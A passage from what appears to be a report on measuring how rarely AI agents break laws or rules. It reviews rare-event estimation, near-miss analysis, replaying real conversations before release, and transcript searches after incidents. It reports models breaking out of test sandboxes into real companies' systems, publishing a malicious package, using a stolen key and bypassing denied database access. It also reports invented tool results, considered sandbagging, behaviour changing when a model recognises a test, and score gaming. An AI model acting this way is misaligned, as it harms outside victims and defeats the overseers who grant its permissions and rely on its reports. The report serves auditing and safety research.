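Another approach is to make the agent fail more often in a controlled way, then correct the estimate for the increase. An early example is *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), which introduced *low-probability estimation*, the task of estimating how often a random input from a stated source will make a model produce a particular token (a word or piece of a word). Wu and Hilton compared importance sampling, which searches for inputs likely to produce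 the token, with extrapolation from the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs. Importance sampling was more accurate on average in the small models they tested.

It can still fail completely on the rarest tokens, because the search often finds no input that produces the token and the estimate is then zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) describes this problem and proposes a way of scoring estimates that stays finite at zero and can penalise underestimates more than overestimates. The best method in the paper's experiments depended on that penalty. A method that tended to overestimate did better when underestimates were penalised heavily, as they would be for an auditor certifying an agent.

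In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) apply importance sampling to responses instead of inputs. They alter a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, sample responses from that version, and correct the result with the importance weighting described earlier. Each harmful response's weight is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version.

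Suppose half of 500 responses from the unsafe version are harmful, and each is 5,000 times as likely from that version as from the original. The estimated rate of harmful responses from the original is then 250/(500 × 5,000), or one in 10,000. Sampling the original model 500 times would probably produce no harmful responses. In the paper's experiments, the method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses.

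These estimates showed that testing one response per query can miss much of the risk. On 313 harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% when it gave its most likely response, but with 74% at least once in 10,000 tries. Rewording a request, even without trying to attack the model, could also change the risk enormously. One request to Phi-4 had an estimated elicitation probability of five in a trillion, while the estimate for a paraphrase was about 0.15%. An auditor who wrote only one version of each scenario could badly misjudge how close the agent was to a violation.

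Angell and colleagues' method requires access to the model's parameters, and they tested it only on single responses from models that do not reason at length. Long episodes would make the importance weights harder to control because the probability ratios for individual actions multiply. If the unsafe version were just 5% less likely than the original to take each of 200 actions, the episode would have an importance weight of about 28,500 and could dominate the estimate.

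Knowing where failures cluster can also reduce the number of runs needed to estimate their rate. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, tested three models on school mathematics problems with changing names and numbers. In one problem, 82% of a model's errors involved the fraction 2/7. Their procedure learned to sample such error-prone inputs more often, and it needed up to 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling for an equally precise estimate. But it learns only from failures, so it would have nothing to learn from if an auditor's tests were all clean. They also left out combinations of model and problem in which failures were too rare to study.

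#### Splitting

*Splitting* breaks a rare event into stages that are each more common. Suppose one run in 100 leads the purchasing agent into a conversation with a rival bidder. The auditor saves those runs and restarts many copies from that point, and one in 100 goes on to discuss prices. Of the copies restarted from there, one in 100 agrees to rig the bid. Multiplying the three fractions gives a probability of one in a million. This takes perhaps a few thousand partial runs instead of several million complete ones. Because the restarts begin from situations the agent actually reached, the auditor does not have to assume that a prepared situation is equivalent to one of these.

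The gains can be smaller in practice. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) estimated the chance that a small model would write a toxic story, which was about one in 80,000 for one prompt. They split partly written responses using signals from inside the model, and their best version was about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling. When they grouped responses at random instead of using an informative signal, splitting was less than a fifth as efficient as ordinary sampling, so an auditor needs a good measure of progress towards the violation.

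Splitting does have an advantage if the definition of a violation changes, for example after a court ruling. Liu and colleagues widened their definition of toxicity and reused the old samples. Most versions of their method stayed within 3% of the reference rate, but two methods specialised to the original definition underestimated the rate by about 60% under the widest definition.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use splitting without access to a model's internals. They estimated the probability of extremely long responses with as few as 200 evaluations. However, they drew their prompts from an artificial distribution over token strings. They present the results as a common reference for comparing models and warn against reading them as deployment rates, so their method would not certify a violation rate.

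### What a near-miss would be for a legal violation

Elicitation probabilities measure how close an agent is to a violation by how often it would fail if it tried again. A *near-miss* is a case in which the agent came measurably close to a violation without committing one. Some laws contain a number that makes closeness easy to measure. If a tax return is due on the 30th, filing it on the 29th is closer to a violation than filing on the 10th. Laws against bribery and bid-rigging contain no such number, so the auditor must choose a scale.

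An agent's written reasoning may be one source of near-misses. On the 0-to-5 severity scale used by Li and colleagues, an agent that considers an unethical strategy but decides against it scores 1. The grading instructions in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) do not count a strategy that an agent considers and clearly rejects, but do count one it adopts as a plan, even if it has not carried the plan out. A legal auditor would need to draw the line between near-misses and violations carefully, because many legal systems punish attempts. An agent that offers to rig a bid, for example, may have committed a violation even if it gets no reply.

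Many of these cases would not show up in the final results alone. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes a model that considered doing badly on a test on purpose before answering honestly, and that in another run looked for a leaked solution but didn't find one. But an agent can also come close to a violation without writing anything about it.

In *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents delegate work on 600 office tasks, each of which reserves some actions for the user's approval, such as sending a letter the agents have drafted. The paper defines a near-miss as a run in which the restriction has weakened or disappeared by the time it reaches the agent doing the work, but no agent takes a reserved action. Taking a reserved action breaches the user's instructions but may be lawful, though the design would also work for legal restrictions.

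Near-misses did not predict violations in this benchmark. Across 40 combinations of models and team structures, the rate at which restrictions were lost had a weak negative correlation with the violation rate (−0.26). In teams with three levels of supervisors, GPT-5.6 Sol had near-misses in about 50% of runs and violations in 1%. A Qwen model in the same structure had near-misses in at most 1.3% of runs and violations in 33.5%, so an auditor who ranked the two models by near-misses would have put them in the wrong order. These rates also imply that nearly all of the Qwen teams' violations occurred in runs where the restriction had not been lost.

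### How road-safety researchers predict crashes

Road engineers have worked on this problem for more than 50 years. Crashes at any one junction are rare, so researchers count *traffic conflicts*, in which road users come close to colliding. A common measure is time to collision, the number of seconds until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction.

*Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) describes how to get from conflicts to crashes. The researcher selects all encounters with a time to collision below some cut-off and reverses the sign, so that more dangerous encounters have higher values. A crash corresponds to a time of zero or less. The researcher then fits a curve called the generalised Pareto distribution to the selected encounters and reads off the probability of reaching zero. The share of conflicts that go beyond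 the cut-off by at least y seconds is

(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ (sigma) sets the scale and ξ (xi) sets the shape of the tail. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ).

Suppose the cut-off is 1.5 seconds and σ is 0.3 seconds. A crash is then a conflict that goes 1.5 seconds beyond the cut-off, and the predicted share of conflicts that are crashes depends strongly on ξ:

| ξ | Predicted crashes per 1,000 conflicts |
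|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17 |
| 0 | 6.7 |
| −0.1 | 1.0 |
| −0.2 | 0 |

With 100 conflicts, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, so data from a tail with ξ = 0 could easily yield any of these estimates. The estimate in the last row implies that crashes are impossible. Traffic researchers can check such predictions against crash records, but if an agent has a clean record, its auditor has no violations to check them against.

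The method also assumes that crashes lie on the same scale as conflicts. *A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection* (2024) explicitly treats ordinary encounters, conflicts and collisions as parts of one spectrum. This is plausible for two cars approaching each other, because their time to collision must fall continuously to zero before they crash, but an AI agent can break a law without first passing through comparable intermediate stages.

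Auditors also cannot borrow a fixed ratio of near-misses to crashes, because the ratio varies between studies. *Analysis of factors affecting crash under risk scenarios* reports 68 crashes and 760 near-crashes from a US study of 100 instrumented cars, or about 11 near-crashes per crash. *Crashing Left vs. Right* describes a larger US study with 1,465 crashes and 2,272 near-crashes, or about 1.6 per crash. That study's definition of a crash included any contact with an object and any case in which a tyre left the road. *Dynamic road section risk identification model based on connected in-vehicle data* notes that researchers also use different cut-offs for near-crashes and so get different counts from the same driving data.

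### Whether near-misses and disasters share causes

People who use near-misses to prevent disasters usually assume that both have the same causes. The best-known source of this idea is the accident pyramid of Herbert Heinrich, who studied insurance records in the 1930s. According to *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations*, Heinrich proposed that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. Many safety managers concluded that reducing minor incidents would also reduce major ones.

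*Quality indicators for ICU*, a set of intensive care guidelines, notes that people call this ratio a "law" although it was only an estimate. More than 30 years later, Frank Bird analysed about 1.75 million accidents and proposed different ratios. *Detection of Common Causes between Air Traffic Serious and Major Incidents* cites a statistical study that supported Heinrich's theory for workplace accidents, and also cites critics who blame major accidents on poor management systems rather than individual actions.

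A stable ratio of near-misses to serious failures would not settle whether they share a cause. Suppose the purchasing agent files 300 late forms for every bribe it pays. If the forms are late because a government website is slow, fixing the website would eliminate the late forms but not the bribery, and the ratio would no longer hold. To show a shared cause, researchers would have to change the rate of one kind of incident and see whether the rate of the other changed too.

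For AI agents, the answer probably differs between violations. An agent that exceeds a spending limit by $10 might exceed it by $10,000 for the same reason. But a general rule is hard to defend, because Xu and colleagues found that the number of near-misses per violation differed by a factor of more than 1,000 between GPT-5.6 Sol and the Qwen model in the same team structure.

### When tail extrapolation fails

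*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that a forecast can also be far too low when deployment contains a rare kind of input that the evaluation set happens to lack. This can happen even if both sets come from the same distribution, as Jones and colleagues assume. A kind of task that makes up one in 100,000 will probably be absent from 1,000 tests but appear about ten times in a million deployment tasks. The ten highest test scores then describe only the other kinds of task.

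Some violations may have no near-misses at all. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) studies agents that break a company's rules because they lack a relevant fact. If the purchasing agent cannot see that a supplier has been sanctioned, it may pay that supplier as confidently as any other. Nothing in its reasoning or its behaviour towards other suppliers would show that it was close to a violation.

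Thresholds in the agent's behaviour cause a similar problem. Suppose the agent refuses every bribe below $50,000 and accepts every larger one. Its elicitation probability would be zero for every test offer from $100 to $10,000, so there would be no upward trend to extend. The estimate also depends on the statistician's cut-off for which cases to fit. A low cut-off includes ordinary cases that may follow a different pattern from the extreme ones, while a high one leaves few cases to fit.

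Even if the tail is perfectly straight, a good estimate of its slope from ten scores would typically be off by about 30%. In the worked example, that error would move the forecast for the top 0.001% of queries from 1.7% to between about 0.5% and 4%, and extrapolating further would widen the range. Schwarzer and Niekum find that with ten scores this noise tends to make the forecast too high, which is the safer direction for certification. However, a curved tail or a missing kind of input can easily outweigh this upward bias.

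In their tests on real user prompts marked as toxic, forecasts of the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word were too low for all eleven models. One example, which they chose for its large error, used 250 prompts to forecast the results for 2,050 others and was too low by a factor of about 60. This is a much worse record than the 34% that Jones and colleagues reported for their own generated requests. Real prompts are probably more varied, and an agent's real tasks would be too.

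Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model so that its worst cases become easier to forecast. On the toxic prompts, this training cut the total squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2, and forecasts improved for 33 of 40 held-out sets. But a model trained on a risk score can learn to lower the score without becoming safer, for example by delaying a forbidden disclosure until after the part of the response that the score covers. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore recommend checking the trained model with measurements not used in training. To rely on such a forecast, an auditor would need to keep some of those measurements secret from the developer.

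## Replaying real conversations before release

An auditor who writes test scenarios has to guess which situations an agent will meet in use. *Deployment simulation* takes situations from real use by giving a new model the openings of past conversations to continue. Williams and colleagues describe how OpenAI does this and compare the method's forecasts with what the models did after release.

### How the method works

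The procedure has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix a grading instruction for each kind of misbehaviour, and count how often the grader finds it. This rate is the forecast.
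5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The company could give a new version of the purchasing agent 3,000 instructions that managers gave the current one last month, along with everything that came before each instruction, and see what the new version does next. Kickback offers would then appear in the test about as often as suppliers made them.

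Only the last response in each conversation is new, so the simulation misses any difference in how users would react to the new model. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues simulated several turns and found no meaningful improvement in the forecasts.

### Forecasts for ChatGPT

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. It left out enterprise accounts, conversations with attached files and OpenAI's coding agent Codex, so the sample probably contained little of the work that companies give to agents. Another OpenAI model graded the responses for 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven covered disallowed content, such as hate or help with crimes. Most of the other nine concerned honesty, such as inventing the results of a web search.

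For GPT-5.4, the researchers preregistered their hypotheses and forecasts, recording them before seeing the outcomes. They filed the first forecasts before the model's release in March 2026. They then improved the simulation and filed final forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before they first looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

#### Direction of change

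A developer may only want to know whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with a set of difficult prompts, real messages that had made earlier models misbehave. Among disallowed-content categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%).

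Three of the six misses for the difficult prompts concerned extremist content, where the measured failure rate was zero for every model and so could not predict whether the real rate would rise or fall. Without those cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 and the difficult prompts in 7 of 10. When the real rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5, neither method did much better than guessing: the simulation was right in 8 of 14 cases and the difficult prompts in 9.

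#### Size of the rates

The next table shows five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, with rates per 100,000 responses. "Calculator hacking" means that the model uses the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
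| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with non-violent illegal conduct | 13.3 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Across three releases, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error factor of 1.5, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger. The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21.

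A forecast that takes much less work is to assume that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the previous one. Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would beat this rule for GPT-5.4, but their test did not support this (p = 0.66). The simulation was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, and its average score was no better. It did beat rate estimates from the difficult prompts (p = 0.047), but the researchers do not treat that result as confirmatory because they had corrected errors in their data after seeing the outcomes.

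The simulation had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. An auditor can't use this pattern to decide which forecast to trust, because nobody knows which rates have changed until after release.

Of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, 12 were too low. An auditor could multiply forecasts by a safety factor to avoid false certifications. A factor of four would have raised 19 of the 20 forecasts to at least the real rate, but calculator hacking would have needed a factor of 21. With a factor of four, an auditor certifying the purchasing agent below 0.1% would have to show a simulated rate below 0.025%, which takes about 12,000 clean cases instead of 2,995. The next release may need a larger factor.

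### Two sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because the test environment does not work like the real one, or because users bring different conversations to the new model. To separate these errors, Williams and colleagues ran another simulation after release, in which GPT-5.4 continued openings from its own real conversations. The total error is then the product of two ratios:

forecast / real rate = (A / B) × (B / real rate)

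Here A, the forecast, is GPT-5.4's simulated rate on GPT-5.2's conversations, and B is GPT-5.4's simulated rate on its own conversations. A divided by B measures the effect of the changed mix of conversations, and B divided by the real rate measures the effect of the environment.

The changed mix alone never caused an error of more than about a factor of 2.5, so at least a factor of eight in the calculator-hacking error must have come from the environment. Chance cannot explain the error, because the forecast used about 200,000 conversations, which would have contained about 70 cases at the real rate, but the simulation produced only about three.

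Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was generating responses through different software from ChatGPT's live system, a mismatch they have since fixed. They also found that the two errors can partly offset each other, so one accurate forecast does not show that the environment is faithful.

A developer can test the environment before release by having the current model replay its own conversations and comparing the resulting rates with the model's known rates. In its safety report on GPT-5.6, OpenAI did this with GPT-5.5 and found that the replayed rates were off by a median factor of 1.5. OpenAI had also published forecasts for GPT-5.5 before releasing it, but could not check them fairly because it had since changed the simulation.

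A forecast that matches the later measurement may still be wrong about the true rate, because the same graders produce both numbers. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000, it will report about 10 cases per 100,000 both before and after release, even for a model that never misbehaves. Violations the grader cannot recognise will be missing from both counts.

### How rare a failure can be

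Another preregistered hypothesis was that GPT-5.4's real conversations would contain no new kind of misaligned behaviour at a rate of about 0.003% or more. This limit comes from the sample of about 700,000 conversations and two assumptions. Williams and colleagues assumed that their search would notice any new kind that appeared at least ten times, and that there would be at most ten new kinds. To keep the total chance of missing one at 5%, each kind could have at most a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The limit is therefore the rate at which

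P(fewer than 10 cases in 700,000) = 0.05/10 = 0.005

A misbehaviour expected to appear 20 times in 700,000, or once in 35,000, meets this condition. The search found no new kind of misbehaviour, which is consistent with the hypothesis.

The limit is inversely proportional to the sample size, so lowering it tenfold would take 7 million conversations. It would be about 0.01% for a simulation with 200,000 conversations. The zero-violation formula gives a much lower limit of about 0.0004% for 700,000 clean conversations, because it assumes a grader knows what to look for and would recognise a single case.

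There is little evidence that the search finds everything that appears ten times. The only example is calculator hacking, which it would have found in a simulation of GPT-5.1 before release, but that behaviour was fairly common.

Much rarer failures will usually not appear at all. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in a million independent ones is

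1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5%

A 95% chance would take about 30 million conversations. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages, and recommends using it alongside red-teaming.

### Simulated tools for coding agents

Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat because one response from a coding agent can involve hundreds of actions that read or change files, databases and websites. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, and recreating all those systems as they were at the time is often impossible.

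Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools. To make its replies realistic, they gave it the original record of the task, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool replies, and read-only access to network services. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex. A judge model then saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the imitating model had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But the researchers had tuned the simulation against this judge over eight rounds, so another judge might find differences that this one missed.

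There is less evidence about whether such simulations forecast well. OpenAI's simulation for GPT-5.6 Sol predicted increases in seriously misaligned actions compared with GPT-5.5, and monitoring of employees' use showed increases of similar size. Some of the replayed tasks came from employees' use of a near-final GPT-5.6 Sol, so this was an easier test than forecasting from GPT-5.5's tasks alone.

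OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a later replay of 54,218 Codex tasks. A monitor rated misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4, where level 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to. It flagged GPT-6 Astra at level 3 or above in 34 tasks (0.063%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 73 (0.135%). Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Among the tasks where neither model's reasoning did, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags at level 3.

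Some of the flagged behaviour was close to unlawful. In one task, Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In another, it wrote directly to a database after it was denied access through the normal route. A person who knowingly did these things to a stranger's systems could be committing a crime. Whether an employee who did them would be committing a crime depends on what the employer had authorised.

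If all 34 flags were unlawful actions, the upper confidence bound on the violation rate would be about 0.083%, just below the 0.1% threshold. But if the simulation understated the rate by a factor of 1.5, which was the median error for ChatGPT, the bound would rise to about 0.125%. OpenAI also warns that these results do not directly measure safety outside the company, where people use the agent differently.

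### Public conversations for outside auditors

Outside auditors rarely have access to a developer's private conversations. One substitute is WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users agreed to share in return for free access to ChatGPT. When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Predictions based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would have the higher rate 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

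In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that 95% of forecasts from WildChat were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. If that held for unlawful actions, the real rate could be just above the 0.1% threshold even with a forecast of 0.01%.

For the six categories most closely tied to agents' work, such as inventing tool results and misreporting completed work, the forecast errors were about 37 times as large as for the other categories. A few very large errors probably account for most of that difference, since the average error across all misalignment categories was a factor of 3.6. WildChat is also a poor match for agents' work, because about two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages.

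Outsiders usually cannot read a model's private reasoning. Hiding this reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misalignment categories from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, although the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. Auditors of unlawful actions may need the reasoning less often, because they take the agent's knowledge as given and judge its actions.

Public data may be more useful for comparing developers. Sheahan and Carroll used GPT-5.4 to check 15 models' responses to 10,000 WildChat prompts for any misaligned behaviour. For the 11 models that also had published Petri results, the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both sets of results may mostly reflect common faults, such as overconfidence, so the agreement is weak evidence about rare and serious violations.

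### Applying the method to unlawful actions

None of these studies measured how often agents break the law. The closest category they measured was responses that help a user with non-violent illegal conduct. A replay audit of the purchasing agent would need a grader that applies the law of a stated jurisdiction to the agent's own actions. Lawyers would have to measure that grader's sensitivity and specificity on real purchasing records.

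To replay a purchase, the auditor needs the agent's mailbox, the supplier records and the payment system roughly as they stood at the time, so the company would have to save these as well as the conversations. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) shows what tests can miss without them. Nubank, a digital bank, tests customer-service agents in simulation before customers use them. Tools that could change anything return invented replies in the correct format, so the tests do not cover delays, lasting changes or side effects in the bank's real systems. A similar test could catch the purchasing agent entering a false customs value, but not filing a form late because the real system was slow. Nubank's batches of 100 runs are useful for finding faults quickly, but 100 runs without a fault would still leave an upper bound of about 3% on the fault rate.

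Bribery and bid-rigging need a second party, so a model would have to play the supplier or the rival bidder. A single new response might show the purchasing agent contacting a rival, but the auditor would often have to simulate several more turns to see whether the two agreed on a price. As the simulation continues, the original record becomes less useful as a guide, and the result depends more on how realistically the model plays the rival.

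Many companies could find enough past tasks to test a threshold of 0.1%. Testing the 0.001% threshold for grave violations takes 299,572 clean cases if the auditor samples from all tasks. A company that makes 20,000 purchases a year would need about 15 years of records to supply that many.

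## Searching past transcripts after an incident

Replaying recent conversations can miss failures that depend on a rare situation. Once such a failure is found, a developer can search stored records for similar ones. The search can cover far more runs than an audit, but the records are not a random sample of the situations the agent will face in use, and the search is usually limited to one kind of event. The results are therefore better evidence about particular cases than about the violation rate.

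### Anthropic's 2026 review

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic began searching its own records two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports on 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model broke into a real organisation's systems. In four of those six runs, the model attacked the same company, so Anthropic counted three incidents.

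In each test, the model had to break into a fictional company's machines and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions set no limits on where it could look. They said it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one and took data from it.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems ran it.
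- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Breaking into computers without permission is a crime in many countries, so an auditor would probably count all six runs as violations. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed the intrusions. An auditor who relied on complaints from victims would have missed those intrusions.

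The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic says this happened because it relied on an AI agent to search the records so that it could disclose the incidents quickly. Anthropic found the transcripts in August while collecting records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. They contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outsider's machine after accidentally making its own target unreachable. The model had tried to give up the task, but another configuration mistake stopped it from doing so.

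Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts flagged by the scan. The review found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious.

### What the pooled rates measure

Dividing the number of affected runs by the number of records gives very different rates for the two searches.

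| Records searched | Affected runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 141,006 test runs | 6 | 1 in 23,500 |
| About 481 million transcripts | 7 | 1 in 69 million |
| The 9.2 million passed on for review | 7 | 1 in 1.3 million |

The wider search covered about 3,400 times as many records and added one affected run. Its much lower rate therefore comes almost entirely from the choice of records, not better behaviour. That choice could determine whether an agent passes. A rate of one in 23,500 is below the purchasing agent's overall threshold of 0.1% but more than four times its 0.001% threshold for grave violations, while one in 69 million is far below both.

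These rates describe how often incidents appear in an archive, so they could help a developer guess how many another archive of the same kind contains. They do not give the chance that a model will break into a real system when it has the opportunity, because in most of the records the model probably had no such opportunity. They also combine several models, so they are not the violation rate of any single model.

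An upper confidence bound would not solve these problems. Six violations in 141,006 independent runs give a bound of about one in 11,900, but it ignores the tests that the search left out. The wider search also looked only for signs of internet access. If a model had agreed on prices with a rival in a simulated market, its transcript might never have reached review.

### Recreating the situation

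Anthropic simulated the situation that led to the incidents to learn how models behave in it. The model again had a hacking task whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted malicious software, deceived a person or broke into an outsider's system. Of 150 runs with Mythos 5, 82% were severely harmful. The rates for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, were 31% and 33%.

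The replication estimates how often a model causes harm once the situation has arisen, while the pooled rate also depends on how often the situation arises. If every model had behaved like Mythos 5, a pooled rate of one in 23,500 would mean that the situation arose in about one run in 19,000. Anthropic does not know how often it arises in real use.

The 82% may be too high even for the situation itself, because the AI model running the simulation tried to provoke misbehaviour. In every harmful run, the tested model had also correctly written that the situation was in some way fake. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of their training or because they recognise the test.

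Such rates also depend heavily on the scenario and on what counts as harm. In the simulated attacks by Järviniemi and colleagues, Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code in 0.3% of runs, about a hundredth of its rate in Anthropic's replication. In Anthropic's simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, none of eight Claude models attacked, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to be more willing to cheat did so in 38% of runs.

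Anthropic also restarted models from saved points in the original transcripts, which showed how much a single outcome can depend on chance. In July it had cited the research model's decision to stop as an encouraging sign. When it reran that model from the same point, the model stopped only about 5.5% of the time.

Further reruns tested what might have prevented an attack. Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in about 69% of reruns. Adding a record showing that the company's website was years old barely changed the rate (67%). A banner forbidding access lowered it to 23%, and what remained was mostly harmless reading of pages and data. An explicit prohibition from the operator lowered it to zero. Opus 4.7 had already identified the company as real, but it usually assumed that it had permission. A company using a similar agent could therefore state which systems are off limits, even without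 knowing how often the agent would otherwise attack one.

### What testing before release had missed

Anthropic writes that its pre-release testing "did not anticipate" the incidents. None of its tests had included a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within the permitted scope. Running the existing tests more often could not have filled this gap. Anthropic has since added such an exercise and is adapting its tests to cover impossible tasks and runs lasting thousands of steps.

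The existing tests were also too imprecise to settle a choice between two versions of Mythos 5. Anthropic had trained one with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, and one without. The version without the exercises scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between training runs. Anthropic released that version because employees found it more usable. Anthropic is now reasonably confident that removing the exercises was a mistake and thinks it probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

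Anthropic also changed its account of the incidents. In July, it called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had said they believed the targets were simulated. By September, it considered the behaviour misaligned and regretted making strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what the models had said. The definition of an unlawful action requires an auditor to assume the agent's knowledge, so an auditor following it would have counted the same runs in July and September.

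### When the grader makes mistakes

Both searches depended on a grader reading the records correctly. A grader's *sensitivity* is the share of real violations it catches, and its *specificity* is the share of lawful cases it clears. Suppose the purchasing agent does 100,000 tasks with a true violation rate of 0.1%, and a model with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity grades them.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
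|---|---|---|---|
| Unlawful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Lawful | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

The grader flags about 1.1% of the tasks, and only about 8% of those flags are real violations. Treating the flag rate as the violation rate would therefore overstate violations by a factor of 11. For half of the flags to be real, the grader's specificity would have to be about 99.91%.

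False alarms become a bigger problem as violations become rarer. If a grader wrongly flagged one transcript in a million, a search of 481 million would produce about 481 false alarms, compared with seven real cases in Anthropic's records.

Missed violations matter more for certification, because they raise the upper bound from a clean audit. At 50% sensitivity the bound doubles, so 3,000 clean tasks support an upper bound of 0.2% instead of 0.1%. A two-stage search finds a violation only if both stages flag it. If each stage catches 90% of violations and their errors are independent, the whole search catches 81%.

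Anthropic's wider scan found all four known incidents, which is some evidence of its sensitivity. But finding four out of four is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a sensitivity as low as 47%. The four incidents are also not quite a fair test, because Anthropic designed the scan after studying them.

Reading a random sample of the rejected transcripts would hardly help. The initial scan rejected about 472 million, and if ten of those contained a serious incident, reviewers would have to read more than 120 million to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. It takes less work to plant known violations among the records and check whether the search finds them. If it finds all of 29 planted cases, reviewers can be 95% confident that it catches at least 90% of cases like those. Real violations may be harder to recognise, so the planted ones should vary in how obvious they are.

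The investigation of the Hugging Face attack had similar difficulties. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) describes how Greenblatt and colleagues, from METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research, reviewed about 1,300 very long transcripts. Agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol helped with the analysis, but they repeatedly left out evidence, made errors and expressed too much confidence. Some major findings emerged only after OpenAI supplied more complete data, and even a perfect grader could not have found them in the earlier records.

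### Correcting the count

If an auditor knows the grader's sensitivity and specificity, the standard correction, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, converts the share of flagged cases into an estimate of the true rate:

true rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists use this formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In the example above, it gives (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1), or 0.1%, which is the true rate.

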